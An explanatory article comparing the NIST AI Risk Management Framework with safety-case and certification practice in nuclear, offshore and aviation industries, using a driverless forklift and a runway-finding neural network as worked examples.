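# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and safety assurance in safety-critical industries

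## Risk management frameworks and safety assurance

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organisations on managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards, published it in 2023 as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* and is now revising it. Safety assurance is older and developed in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, where a company must produce evidence that a dangerous operation is safe enough before starting it, often for a regulator to judge.

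The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and safety assurance standards both bear on whether a company should switch on an AI system that could injure someone. Suppose the system is a driverless forklift truck that uses a camera and a neural network to detect people in a warehouse. The AI RMF gives the truck's owner a process for deciding who answers for the truck, working out what could go wrong and for whom, measuring those risks, acting on them and continuing to check. An assurance standard requires the company to demonstrate that this truck, at this speed and in this sort of warehouse, is unlikely enough to hit anybody. A company can run the process well and still end up with an unsafe truck, while a badly run company might own a safe one but nobody would have good reason to believe it was safe.

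### Basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as the forklift moving towards a person its camera has missed. Standards bodies define the term differently, which can affect which hazards a standard covers. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) compares the general definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a potential source of harm, with the narrower one in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which covers only harm from a malfunction. When a neural network misses someone in a dark coat, no part has broken and the software has run as its developers built it, so it has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. Carmakers needed a further standard, ISO 21448, for such hazards.

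Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of the AI RMF that sets out its vocabulary, includes damage to civil liberties, communities and the environment among the harms, along with bodily injury. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that many engineering standards count only physical harm. A company could therefore complete a thorough AI RMF review of the forklift in which running someone over was one of a dozen harms listed.

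Residual risk is the risk left after the company has taken measures to reduce it. A machine that works among people always has some, because, as Nolte and colleagues argue, its designers cannot foresee every situation it will encounter. Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation, a regulator or society is ready to accept. The decision to switch the machine on depends on whether the residual risk is within that tolerance, so it matters who sets it. NIST does not set one. It refers companies to existing laws and industry norms and, where there are none, tells them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be much use where tolerances remain unsettled. In most assurance regimes, someone outside the company sets the tolerance, or at least the test for it.

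Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets set requirements, and it can be no better than those requirements. An integrity level sets how rigorous the work on a function must be, based on the harm its failure could cause. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe how integrity levels are used in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic and software safety functions in general. Engineers rate the risk that would follow if a function failed, use that rating to assign a safety integrity level (SIL), and look up in a table which measures that level requires at each step of development.

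A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A drastically shortened one for the forklift might run:

- Claim: the truck is acceptably safe for moving pallets at walking pace in Warehouse A, where only trained staff work.
- Argument: it could seriously injure someone only by running into them or dropping a load on them; it stops short of any person in its path, and a mechanical guard holds the load.
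- Evidence: the hazard analysis, load tests on the guard, braking tests with a full load on the warehouse floor, and detection trials with staff in their ordinary work clothes.

The middle line distinguishes a safety case from a folder of test results. It commits the company to reasoning that a sceptic can challenge step by step, and it makes assumptions explicit. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. The argument holds only if the heat shows through the workers' clothing, so the safety case may have to restrict what they wear. Real safety cases contain many linked claims, which engineers often draw as diagrams. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), organisations often use safety cases for "go/no go" decisions, such as whether to build, buy, deploy or license a system.

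### Prescriptive, goal-based and management-system standards

A prescriptive standard lists things to do. Under Britain's 1965 power press regulations, for example, nobody could use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Wilkinson (2002), then an Australian offshore safety official, recalls in *Safety Cases* that many people credited these rules with a dramatic fall in accidents. He doubted that anyone had done the research to show why, and suspected that the rules would have achieved much less without factory inspectors to enforce them.

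A goal-based standard sets a required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Wilkinson's example is a line from the Factories Act 1961: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The Act did not list the dangerous parts or describe a fence, so the factory owner had to work that out and be ready to defend the answer. Most safety case regimes are based on such rules. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lets the company that must write a safety case decide its content and level of detail.

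A management-system standard requires organizations to run a process. Management-based regulation makes this a legal requirement. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) defines such regulation as requiring firms to evaluate the risks their business creates and to develop their own plan for managing them. The AI RMF takes the same approach, but it is voluntary.

For AI, Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour management-based regulation. A prescriptive rule works only if the regulator knows in advance which actions are right, and AI products are too varied and change too fast for that. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model could still discriminate through postcodes, and the ban might stop developers from checking whether it does. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) extends the argument to performance standards,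 which specify results and would be hard for a regulator to monitor or enforce when a model has so many possible uses.

The argument for management-based rules is persuasive for chatbots but much weaker for physical machines such as forklifts. Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI-assisted braking system should still have to pass the standard brake test, since its task is narrow and well defined. Most machines that can seriously injure people are more like the braking system than a chatbot. A firm can also complete every step a management-based rule requires and still put a dangerous product into use, a gap that matters more as the potential harm increases.

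### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation. A 1957 fire in a plutonium production reactor at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. A new Act passed that year required every nuclear plant to hold a licence, and an adequate safety case is one of the standard licence conditions.

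Chemical plants came next, after an explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 workers and a release of dioxin contaminated the area around Seveso, in Italy, two years later. Regulations of 1984 required British manufacturers to write a safety report on each major site. Manufacturers only had to supply information, as Barrell (1992), head of the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. The regulations also did not apply offshore.

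On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Cullen also wanted offshore law to move from prescriptive rules to goal setting.

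The regulations that followed in 1992 went further than the onshore rules in two ways. An operator had to demonstrate that its safety management was adequate and that it had cut the risk from major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". HSE then had to accept the case, and once a transitional period ended in November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted case. "Reasonably practicable" lets a company weigh a risk against the cost and trouble of removing it, but Barrell was clear that the burden of proof stays with the company. Wilkinson explains that once HSE accepts a case, the operator's account of how it will keep the installation safe becomes binding, and departing from it is an offence. A goal-based regime therefore ends up producing prescriptive rules, but each company writes them for its own plant.

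It is hard to establish whether these changes made the North Sea safer. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. But HSE was assessing its own regulations after about two years, and the risk figures came from a limited number of the companies' own safety cases. Of 21 companies surveyed for the evaluation, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report.

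Wilkinson describes an operator that, while preparing its safety case, found long runs of pressure relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. He thought the main benefit came from this kind of work, and much less from the resulting document. He had also seen poor installations whose safety cases made them look somewhat better than they were. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for the extreme form of this, in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made.

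### Why learned software is hard to assure

Safety engineering traditionally follows the V-model. Engineers break the requirements for a whole system down into requirements for smaller and smaller parts, until they reach pieces they can build. Then they work back up, checking every piece and every assembly against the matching requirement. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) cites Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, who argues that machine learning breaks this model because its results are probabilistic. The forklift's developers, for example, can write "stop for people" at the top of the V, but nobody can write the lower-level requirements that say which patterns of pixels are a person, so the developers trained a network on examples instead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the "specification bottleneck",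 because a formal proof needs a stated property and a test needs a pass criterion, but the requirements for learned systems are rarely complete.

Because a model's behaviour comes from data, faults in the data can become faults in behaviour that are hard to trace. Schnitzer and colleagues cite evidence that standard object detectors recognise pedestrians with light skin markedly better than those with dark skin. The cause might lie in which pictures the developers collected, how they prepared them, or the error measure they trained the model to minimise.

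Engineers cannot establish that a large neural network is safe by reading its software, because the network consists of up to trillions of interacting numbers that no one can follow like ordinary code. Testing also provides weaker evidence than it would for a simpler machine, because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. For example, a machine that has stopped a hundred times for a man in a yellow vest may still fail to stop for a man in an orange one.

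However, engineers can also blame AI for problems that have other causes. Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty with automated vehicles comes from the open world they drive in, and would remain if programmers had written every line by hand. The problems they consider specific to AI are its opacity, its sensitivity to small changes and the question of whether a dataset is good enough. This distinction is useful in practice. For example, closing the warehouse to visitors makes the forklift's surroundings more predictable, whatever software it runs, but doesn't make the network easier to understand.

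Integrity levels raise a different problem. Adler and Klaes note that a safety function at SIL 4, the highest level, should fail only once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it has to act. They report that learned models for common classification tasks err once in every 10 to 1,000 times, a rate 10 to 10,000 times higher. Those error rates date from 2022, and better models will narrow the gap, but their other objection should last longer. The failure targets apply only to random hardware faults. For software, the standards prescribe measures without stating how effective they must be, so a committee that drew up new measures for neural networks would have no figure to show that they were as good as the old ones.

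Management-system standards avoid that problem because they set no failure rate, but the people running the process still have to measure something. NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and adds that being unable to measure a risk does not mean it is high or low.

Learned software can also change after approval. If the forklift's maker retrains the network on new pictures, the detection trials in the safety case were run on a network that is no longer in the truck. The evidence can also become out of date without any change to the network, for example if the warehouse issues new uniforms. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, therefore makes any declaration of assurance depend on continued monitoring and periodic retesting. Nolte and colleagues ask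 the same of carmakers, and in severe cases expect them to take the whole fleet off the road until they fix the fault.

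## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and what it says about safety

Much like Kapusta and Nolte, NIST expects a company to keep testing an AI system for as long as it runs. It also expects the company to show, before switching the system on, that it is safe. NIST states this second expectation in one sentence of a 72-item list, and had to word it to apply to both a driverless forklift and a program that sorts job applications.

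The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to write the framework. According to NIST's online overview, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST deliberately aimed for broad guidance that any organisation could apply to any AI technology, whatever laws the organisation operated under. An appendix to the AI RMF lists NIST's original aims, which included being "pro-innovation" and "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive".

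### Characteristics, functions and profiles

The first half of the AI RMF describes what makes an AI system trustworthy. NIST names seven characteristics and treats validity and reliability, meaning that the system does its intended job accurately and dependably, as the foundation for the rest. The other six are safety; security and resilience; openness and accountability; explanations that people can follow; privacy; and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST expects the seven to conflict at times. For example, keeping the forklift's camera footage could help a warehouse investigate near misses and improve safety, but it would intrude on the staff's privacy. NIST leaves the company to settle such conflicts openly and give its reasons. It does not rank the characteristics, but it does say that risks of serious injury or death should be addressed first.

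The second half, called the Core, sets out the work in four functions. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What it could involve for the forklift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Naming the executives who answer for the truck, training staff, planning how to retire it |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Writing down where the truck will work, who walks there, what its camera cannot see and how much risk the company will accept |
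| Measure | 4 | 22 | Testing detection and braking, tracking faults, recording any risk that nobody can measure |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Deciding whether to put the truck to work, preparing for a collision, keeping a way to switch it off |

Govern applies throughout, and NIST expects most users to move on to Map next. Each subcategory describes a result that the company should be able to show. Map 1.5, for instance, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." But NIST says the Core is not a checklist. A company may pick the subcategories that suit its resources and, once it has some governance in place, carry out the functions in any order. It can therefore leave out the subcategory on safety and still truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF.

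The Core has an online Playbook, which is also voluntary. For each subcategory, the Playbook gives a short explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in the company's records, and a reading list.

A profile adapts the framework to one sector, technology or use. NIST's examples include profiles for hiring and fair housing. A company can also write a "current" profile of how it manages AI risk today and a "target" profile of how it wants to manage it, then work on the gaps between them. NIST sets no template, and outsiders can write profiles too, as researchers at Berkeley have done for general-purpose AI models.

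The main profile so far is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, for systems that produce text, images and other content. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) summarises it as twelve areas of risk that generative AI creates or makes worse, with more than 200 suggested actions sorted under the four functions. One of the twelve is confabulation, NIST's word for confidently stated but false output. The profile gives developers many more things to try than the Core does, but they are still suggestions. In April 2026, NIST announced on the home page of its *AI Risk Management Framework* that it was planning another profile, for critical infrastructure.

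### The definition of "safe"

NIST takes its definition of safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. A system is safe if, "under defined conditions", it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. By this definition, a system can be unsafe even if nothing malfunctions, as when an automated forklift fails to detect a person in a dark coat.

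Taken literally, the definition is too strict to use because it makes no allowance for probability. Any heavy truck that works near people will occasionally endanger one of them. NIST only introduces an acceptable level of risk later, in the Core. The words "defined conditions", however, make the definition more lenient, because the company defines those conditions. If it defines them as Warehouse A in daylight with trained staff, a truck that is dangerous at dusk could still count as safe. NIST partly addresses this problem in its passage on robustness, which says a system should also minimize harm in unexpected settings.

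NIST then lists some practical approaches: thorough simulation, tests in the setting where the system will work, real-time monitoring, and a way for people to step in or shut the system down. It adds that AI safety work should "take cues" from fields such as transportation and healthcare, and align with existing guidelines or standards for the sector or application.

The framework does not specify which cues to take. Aircraft makers run many simulations, but they must also satisfy a regulator before an airliner can carry passengers. A forklift company could copy the simulations, skip the regulator, and still have followed the advice to take cues from transportation. The advice to align with existing standards is more concrete, but it only helps where a suitable standard exists, and the older standards fit neural networks badly, as the previous section explained.

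### Measure 2.6 and the decision to go ahead

Measure 2.6 is the subcategory on safety. In it NIST asks for four things:

- The company evaluates the system regularly for the safety risks that it identified under Map.
- The system that it is about to deploy "is demonstrated to be safe".
- The residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance.
- The system can fail safely, particularly when someone operates it "beyond its knowledge limits".

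"Demonstrated" is a stronger word than NIST uses for most other characteristics. For security, fairness and privacy, the company only has to evaluate or examine the risks and document the results. It could meet Measure 2.11 by finding that its system was quite unfair and documenting this, but it could not meet Measure 2.6 by finding that its forklift was dangerous and documenting that. Only two other subcategories of Measure call for a demonstration. Measure 2.5 covers whether the system is valid and reliable, and Measure 2.3 covers how it performs in conditions similar to those where it will work.

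On paper, NIST asks for evidence about a particular system before anyone switches it on, much as an assurance standard does. This is easy to miss if one thinks of the AI RMF as purely about process.

The requirement to fail safely is also serious. For the forklift, this mostly means stopping. Its knowledge limits are roughly those of the pictures its developers trained it on, and the company should have recorded them under Map 2.2. But a neural network trained without pictures of people in reflective rain capes may classify a cape as shrink-wrapped pallets, and the forklift would then drive on with no sign that anything is wrong. NIST accepts that people may have to intervene where a system cannot detect its own errors. In a warehouse they would have about a second, so the company would do better to fit a separate device, such as a bumper that cuts the power on contact.

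Manage 1.1 covers the decision to go ahead. Someone determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether its development or deployment should proceed. Under Govern 2.3, the company's executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. But NIST does not make the decision to proceed depend on Measure 2.6, and never says that a company must not proceed if it has failed to demonstrate safety. The heading of Manage 1 does tell the company to act on what it learned from Map and Measure, and a sensible executive would read Manage 1.1 and Measure 2.6 together, but the framework does not require it.

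A smaller problem is that the AI RMF defines residual risk in two ways. The first half of the document uses the usual definition, the risk that remains after treatment. Manage 1.4 instead defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". This is the section under which the company documents residual risks for buyers and users. Suppose the forklift's maker fits a soft bumper that makes collisions less harmful. Some risk of injury remains, and under the first definition it belongs in the records. Under the second, the maker could argue that it had mitigated the collision risk and so had nothing to list. NIST probably did not intend this, but buyers rely on those records.

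### What the Playbook suggests

NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on that function, lists about a page of suggested actions for Measure 2.6. For the forklift, they would be roughly as follows.

The company starts with simulations and recorded test data before it runs a truck in a real warehouse. It then stress-tests the truck, with help from people who know warehouses, in difficult conditions that are likely to occur and in some beyond the truck's known limits. It recreates the circumstances of past accidents and near misses. It also tries "chaos engineering", which means causing faults on purpose to see how the truck responds, perhaps by unplugging the camera while the truck is moving. Throughout, it records the range of conditions in which the truck has failed safely.

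Once the truck is at work, the company monitors it in real time and collects statistics on injuries, downtime and how quickly staff respond to incidents. The company also writes and rehearses an incident plan. It keeps comparing these results with its risk tolerance and modifies the truck to fail safely in a wider range of conditions.

This is good advice, and a company that followed all of it would learn a lot about its truck. One of the suggestions an assurance engineer would find most useful appears elsewhere, under Measure 2.5, though safety engineers would consider it a core part of the safety work. NIST advises the company to define the operating conditions for which it will validate the system, watch for use outside them, and log each attempt at such use.

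The framework advises taking cues from transportation and healthcare, but its reading list for Measure 2.6 contains no safety standard for aircraft, vehicles, medical devices or industrial machinery. The list includes two collections of AI incidents, a machine learning tutorial, some research papers, and Chaos Monkey, a tool that Netflix built to switch off its own servers at random. This technique, called chaos engineering, is reasonable for a video service, where a failed test interrupts some viewers' films. Testing a forklift this way could injure people, so the company would have to clear the area first.

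The suggested actions also do not specify what a demonstration of safety should look like. All of them generate evidence, but none involves explaining why the evidence is enough. A safety case would apparently qualify, but so would test results with no accompanying argument.

NIST also does not say how good the results must be. The company should test "thoroughly" and compare the results with its own tolerance, so two companies could do very different amounts of testing and both say that they had followed Measure 2.6. Suppose a company runs trials in which a dummy moves into the truck's path, and the truck stops every time. If the truck's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* clean trials the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A company that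 will tolerate one failure in 100 needs about 300 clean trials, which it could run in a few days. One that will tolerate only one in 100,000 needs about 300,000. Both figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real working conditions, which is optimistic.

The third open question is who judges the demonstration. In the Playbook, NIST says that independent auditors "may bring important independent perspectives". Measure 1.3 is a little firmer, calling for regular assessments that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, "and/or" independent assessors, so a colleague from another team is enough. The company should also consult users, outside specialists and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company with a high risk tolerance can therefore set a lenient threshold and also decide that it doesn't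 need to consult these groups about it.

NIST had some reason to be vague in 2023 about how developers should demonstrate safety. In an appendix to the AI RMF, it admits that standards for testing AI software are underdeveloped, and that except in the simplest cases developers cannot document AI to the standard expected of ordinary software. NIST would have struggled to prescribe the form of a demonstration that few developers knew how to produce. This is a weaker reason for not requiring outside review, since a company can always find an outsider to look at whatever evidence it has.

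### Risk tolerance and when to stop

The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". But it says that where a system presents unacceptable levels of risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples of unacceptable risk are cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present.

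The two passages are compatible, but the second is weaker than it looks, because a company that decides what is unacceptable has only been told to stop when it thinks it should. Because of the examples, a company whose forklifts were already breaking people's legs could not easily claim to be following the AI RMF while it kept them running, whatever tolerance it had written down. The examples are less help before the first accident, when most assurance work happens. NIST does not define "catastrophic", or say how likely a catastrophe has to be before its risk counts as "present". The instruction to stop also appears only in the introductory half of the document. The closest provision in the Core, Manage 2.4, has the company keep the means to switch off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use, but does not require the company to use them.

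NIST has a decent case for not setting a risk tolerance. It argues that acceptable risk depends on the application and the setting, and changes as technology and social norms change. No single figure could cover both a forklift and a program that sorts job applications, which injures no one but may treat thousands of people unfairly. NIST also warns that companies that try to eliminate risk entirely will waste resources they could have spent on their worst problems. Many sectors already have thresholds in law or in standards, so a figure from NIST would have either repeated the sector's rule or caused confusion by contradicting it.

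That last point is the strongest, but it also shows a problem with the approach. Leaving the threshold to others works when someone else sets one, but otherwise the company sets its own. NIST describes risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". That description suits financial risks, because a company that gambles with its own money bears the loss. The forklift's owner also bears some of the risk of an accident, through compensation and lost work, but the person in the dark coat bears the part that matters most and has no say in the threshold unless the company chooses to ask.

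The company sets its tolerance under Map, which normally comes before Measure. But NIST lets users take the functions in any order, so a company could test the truck first and then set its tolerance just above the result. Setting the tolerance before the test would burden a company very little. NIST could require this in a future version and keep the flexibility it values, because it wouldn't have to choose any numbers.

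NIST writes that using the AI RMF alone will not bring about the accountability, culture or incentives that risk management needs, and that these depend on commitment from senior management. In the assurance regimes, much of that commitment exists because managers know that a regulator can refuse approval.

### Legal status

The AI RMF is voluntary, and companies cannot be certified against it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks AI policy, lists it as non-binding in its *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A company that wants a certificate can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. Dhiman explains that accredited bodies certify companies against this standard, typically for three years with a yearly check. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, so a warehouse could not use it to determine whether a particular truck was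 safe. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law and applies to particular systems. In 2026, the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI built into products until August 2028.

Voluntary guidance can acquire some legal force when other rules refer to it. Dhiman reports that US agencies increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline, including when they buy AI systems, and that it has appeared in state law. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, with which a company can escape liability even if the accusation against it is true. The act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the defence would not have applied to unsafe machinery. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026.

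This kind of defence rewards a company for its process. That makes some sense for discrimination, where legislators may want to encourage companies to look for problems that are hard to see. In physical safety, it could protect a company that documented everything, set itself a lax risk tolerance and met it. A legislature that wanted to use the AI RMF this way would need to set the threshold itself or cite a standard that has one.

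A 2023 executive order promoted the AI RMF until President Trump's administration rescinded the order in January 2025. The framework did not depend on the order and stayed in place.

### Evidence of effect

When NIST published the AI RMF, it said its future activities would include evaluations of the framework's effectiveness and ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in how trustworthy AI systems are. In July 2026, three and a half years later, NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) still contained that promise in the same words. Individual companies may well have found the framework useful, and Dhiman calls it widely adopted, but adoption does not show that the framework has made anyone safer.

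NIST also lists nine benefits it expects users to see, including better processes for managing risk, clearer procedures for deciding whether to deploy a system, a stronger risk culture, and more capacity for testing. All nine concern the organisation. The list does not include fewer accidents, though accidents would presumably fall if users achieved the listed benefits.

Measuring the AI RMF's effect on accidents would be difficult. Companies choose whether to use it, and careful companies are probably more likely to do so, so a lower accident rate among users could reflect the care they already took. They also use different parts of it. HSE had trouble showing that safety cases had made the North Sea safer, even though it had a known list of installations that all had to follow the same regulations. NIST has no comparable list of companies using the AI RMF. The Playbook does suggest that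 companies collect figures on injuries and system failures, "in anticipation of potential information sharing". If enough of them did so and shared the results, NIST would have some data to work with.

### The revision and the change of name

NIST is revising version 1.0. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the online copy of the framework's opening pages, carried a notice of the revision in August 2026, and NIST had apparently not released a draft by early December. NIST will revise the Playbook after it finishes the framework. It had always planned a formal review by 2028, but this revision also has a political origin. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

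The new version may not have "AI" in its title. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, so the new term covers the same systems. Giella found that agencies had mostly complied, but that both terms were still appearing on their websites.

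NIST's site also mixes the old and new terms. Its general page on AI is now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), last edited the day after the order, but the "AI Risk Management Framework" is still listed there under its old name. New publications use the new term. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report, issued in November, on how organisations handle AI failures and attacks. The report came out of a May workshop with more than 400 participants, and the future work it lists includes clarifying who is responsible for what when an incident involves a model's developer, the company that deployed it and its users. The Playbook's advice to rehearse an incident plan is hard to follow until the forklift's owner and the supplier of its neural network have agreed on how to divide those responsibilities.

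The White House's instructions do not obviously affect the safety text, since neither the definition of "safe" nor Measure 2.6 mentions any of the three topics. The most obvious target is the category Govern 3, which begins with the words "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". A less direct risk to safety lies in the Playbook's advice on Measure 2.2, which suggests that companies break down their test results by race, age, gender, ability and other characteristics. An editor removing references to diversity might well cut that line. That breakdown would show whether the forklift's camera detects people with dark skin less reliably than people with light skin. This fault, which researchers have already found in standard pedestrian detectors, could kill someone in a warehouse.

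## Aircraft certification and machine learning

NIST leaves each company to set its own risk tolerance, but aviation regulators set it for companies that build airliners. No airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU.

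Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in pictures from a camera in an airliner's nose. As the airliner comes in to land, the network marks the corners of the runway in each picture. An ordinary program uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position, and the autopilot uses that position to steer. An airliner with this system could land itself at airports that lack the radio beams most automatic landings rely on.

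### Failure classes and target rates

Certification work starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and put each failure into one of five classes by how severe its effects would be. SAE International, which writes standards for vehicles and aircraft, describes the methods in ARP4761A. The companion standard, ARP4754B, covers the development of the aircraft's systems, from requirements for the whole aircraft down to those for a single computer. SAE published the current editions of both in December 2023.

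The runway finder's failures fall into several classes. If it stops working and a warning sounds, the pilots land the aircraft themselves or climb away and try again, so this failure is probably minor. If it places the runway 40 metres too far left in clear weather, the pilots should notice, but they have little time to react, so the engineers might call this failure major or hazardous. In thick fog the pilots would not see the same mistake until too late, so that failure is catastrophic, meaning it could kill many people and would usually destroy the aircraft. These classifications rest on assumptions about how pilots will react, and one that Boeing made for the 737 MAX was wrong.

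For large airliners, the regulators' guidance sets a maximum acceptable rate for each class of failure. Each possible catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This figure comes from rough arithmetic. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Officials then assumed, without counting them, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided that rate equally among them to get one in a billion for each.

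The regulations also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is. A system that finds the runway for landing in fog would therefore need at least a second camera and a second computer.

### Software levels under DO-178C

A second computer helps if the first one breaks, but if both run the same program, a mistake in it will make both fail on the same picture. Engineers can estimate how often cameras break from the records of other cameras, but nobody has a reliable rate for how often a program will meet circumstances that its programmers got wrong. Aviation instead demands more careful work where the consequences of failure are worse. Under ARP4754B, engineers convert the failure class into a development assurance level from A to E. For software, they then follow DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA drew up with its European counterpart,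 EUROCAE.

| Failure class | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
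| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 | No coverage objective |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 | 0 | No coverage objective |

An objective is something the company must be able to show from its records, for example that its requirements are accurate or its test procedures are correct. Level A has only two more objectives than level B. The levels differ more in independence, which means that someone other than the author of a piece of work has to check it. That person may work for the same company.

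Many of the objectives concern traceability. Suppose one requirement is that the autopilot must disconnect if the two computers' estimates of the runway's position differ by more than 10 metres. The developers break this down into detailed low-level requirements, write code for each, and record the links in both directions. They can then find any requirement that has no code, which means the program lacks a function, and any code that has no requirement, which means the program can do something nobody asked for.

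Structural coverage is a check on the tests. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests reached. At level C, every statement must have run at least once. At level B, every decision must also have come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might sound an alarm if the computers disagree, the aircraft is below 500 feet and the autopilot is on. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough: all three conditions true, and each condition false while the other two are true. When the tests miss some code, the developers have to find out whether they forgot a test, forgot a requirement or wrote something the aircraft does not need.

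### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

None of these objectives measures how often the software fails. The runway finder would need an impossible number of failure-free flight hours to show that it rarely fails, although such a test would be simpler.

The 3/*n* bound from the forklift trials also works when *n* counts hours instead of trials. After *n* hours with no failures, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites statistical work from 1934 and 1983 for this bound and notes that such guarantees hold only for the configuration that was tested.

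To get 3/*n* down to one in a billion, the company needs three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would need about 4.7 billion hours in all. If it corrected the fault instead, it would have a new program and need to start counting again.

The runway finder works only during landings, which makes testing it slightly easier. If the average flight lasts two hours, one failure in a billion flight hours is one in 500 million landings, and the company needs 1.5 billion landings without a failure. The same calculation gives 15 million landings for a hazardous failure and 150,000 for a major one. The company could put cameras on those thousand aircraft and run the network in the background while the pilots landed as usual. It would record 150,000 landings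 in about five weeks and 15 million in ten years.

Simulators can produce landings much faster, but the bound then applies only to simulated landings. If simulated fog differs from real fog in a way that affects the network, a billion successful landings in the simulator may be very weak evidence of how it will perform at an actual airport. Counting pictures instead of landings does not work either. The company would soon have billions at 30 pictures a second, but pictures from the same approach are nearly identical, and a network that misses the runway in one because of low sun will probably miss it in the next hundred.

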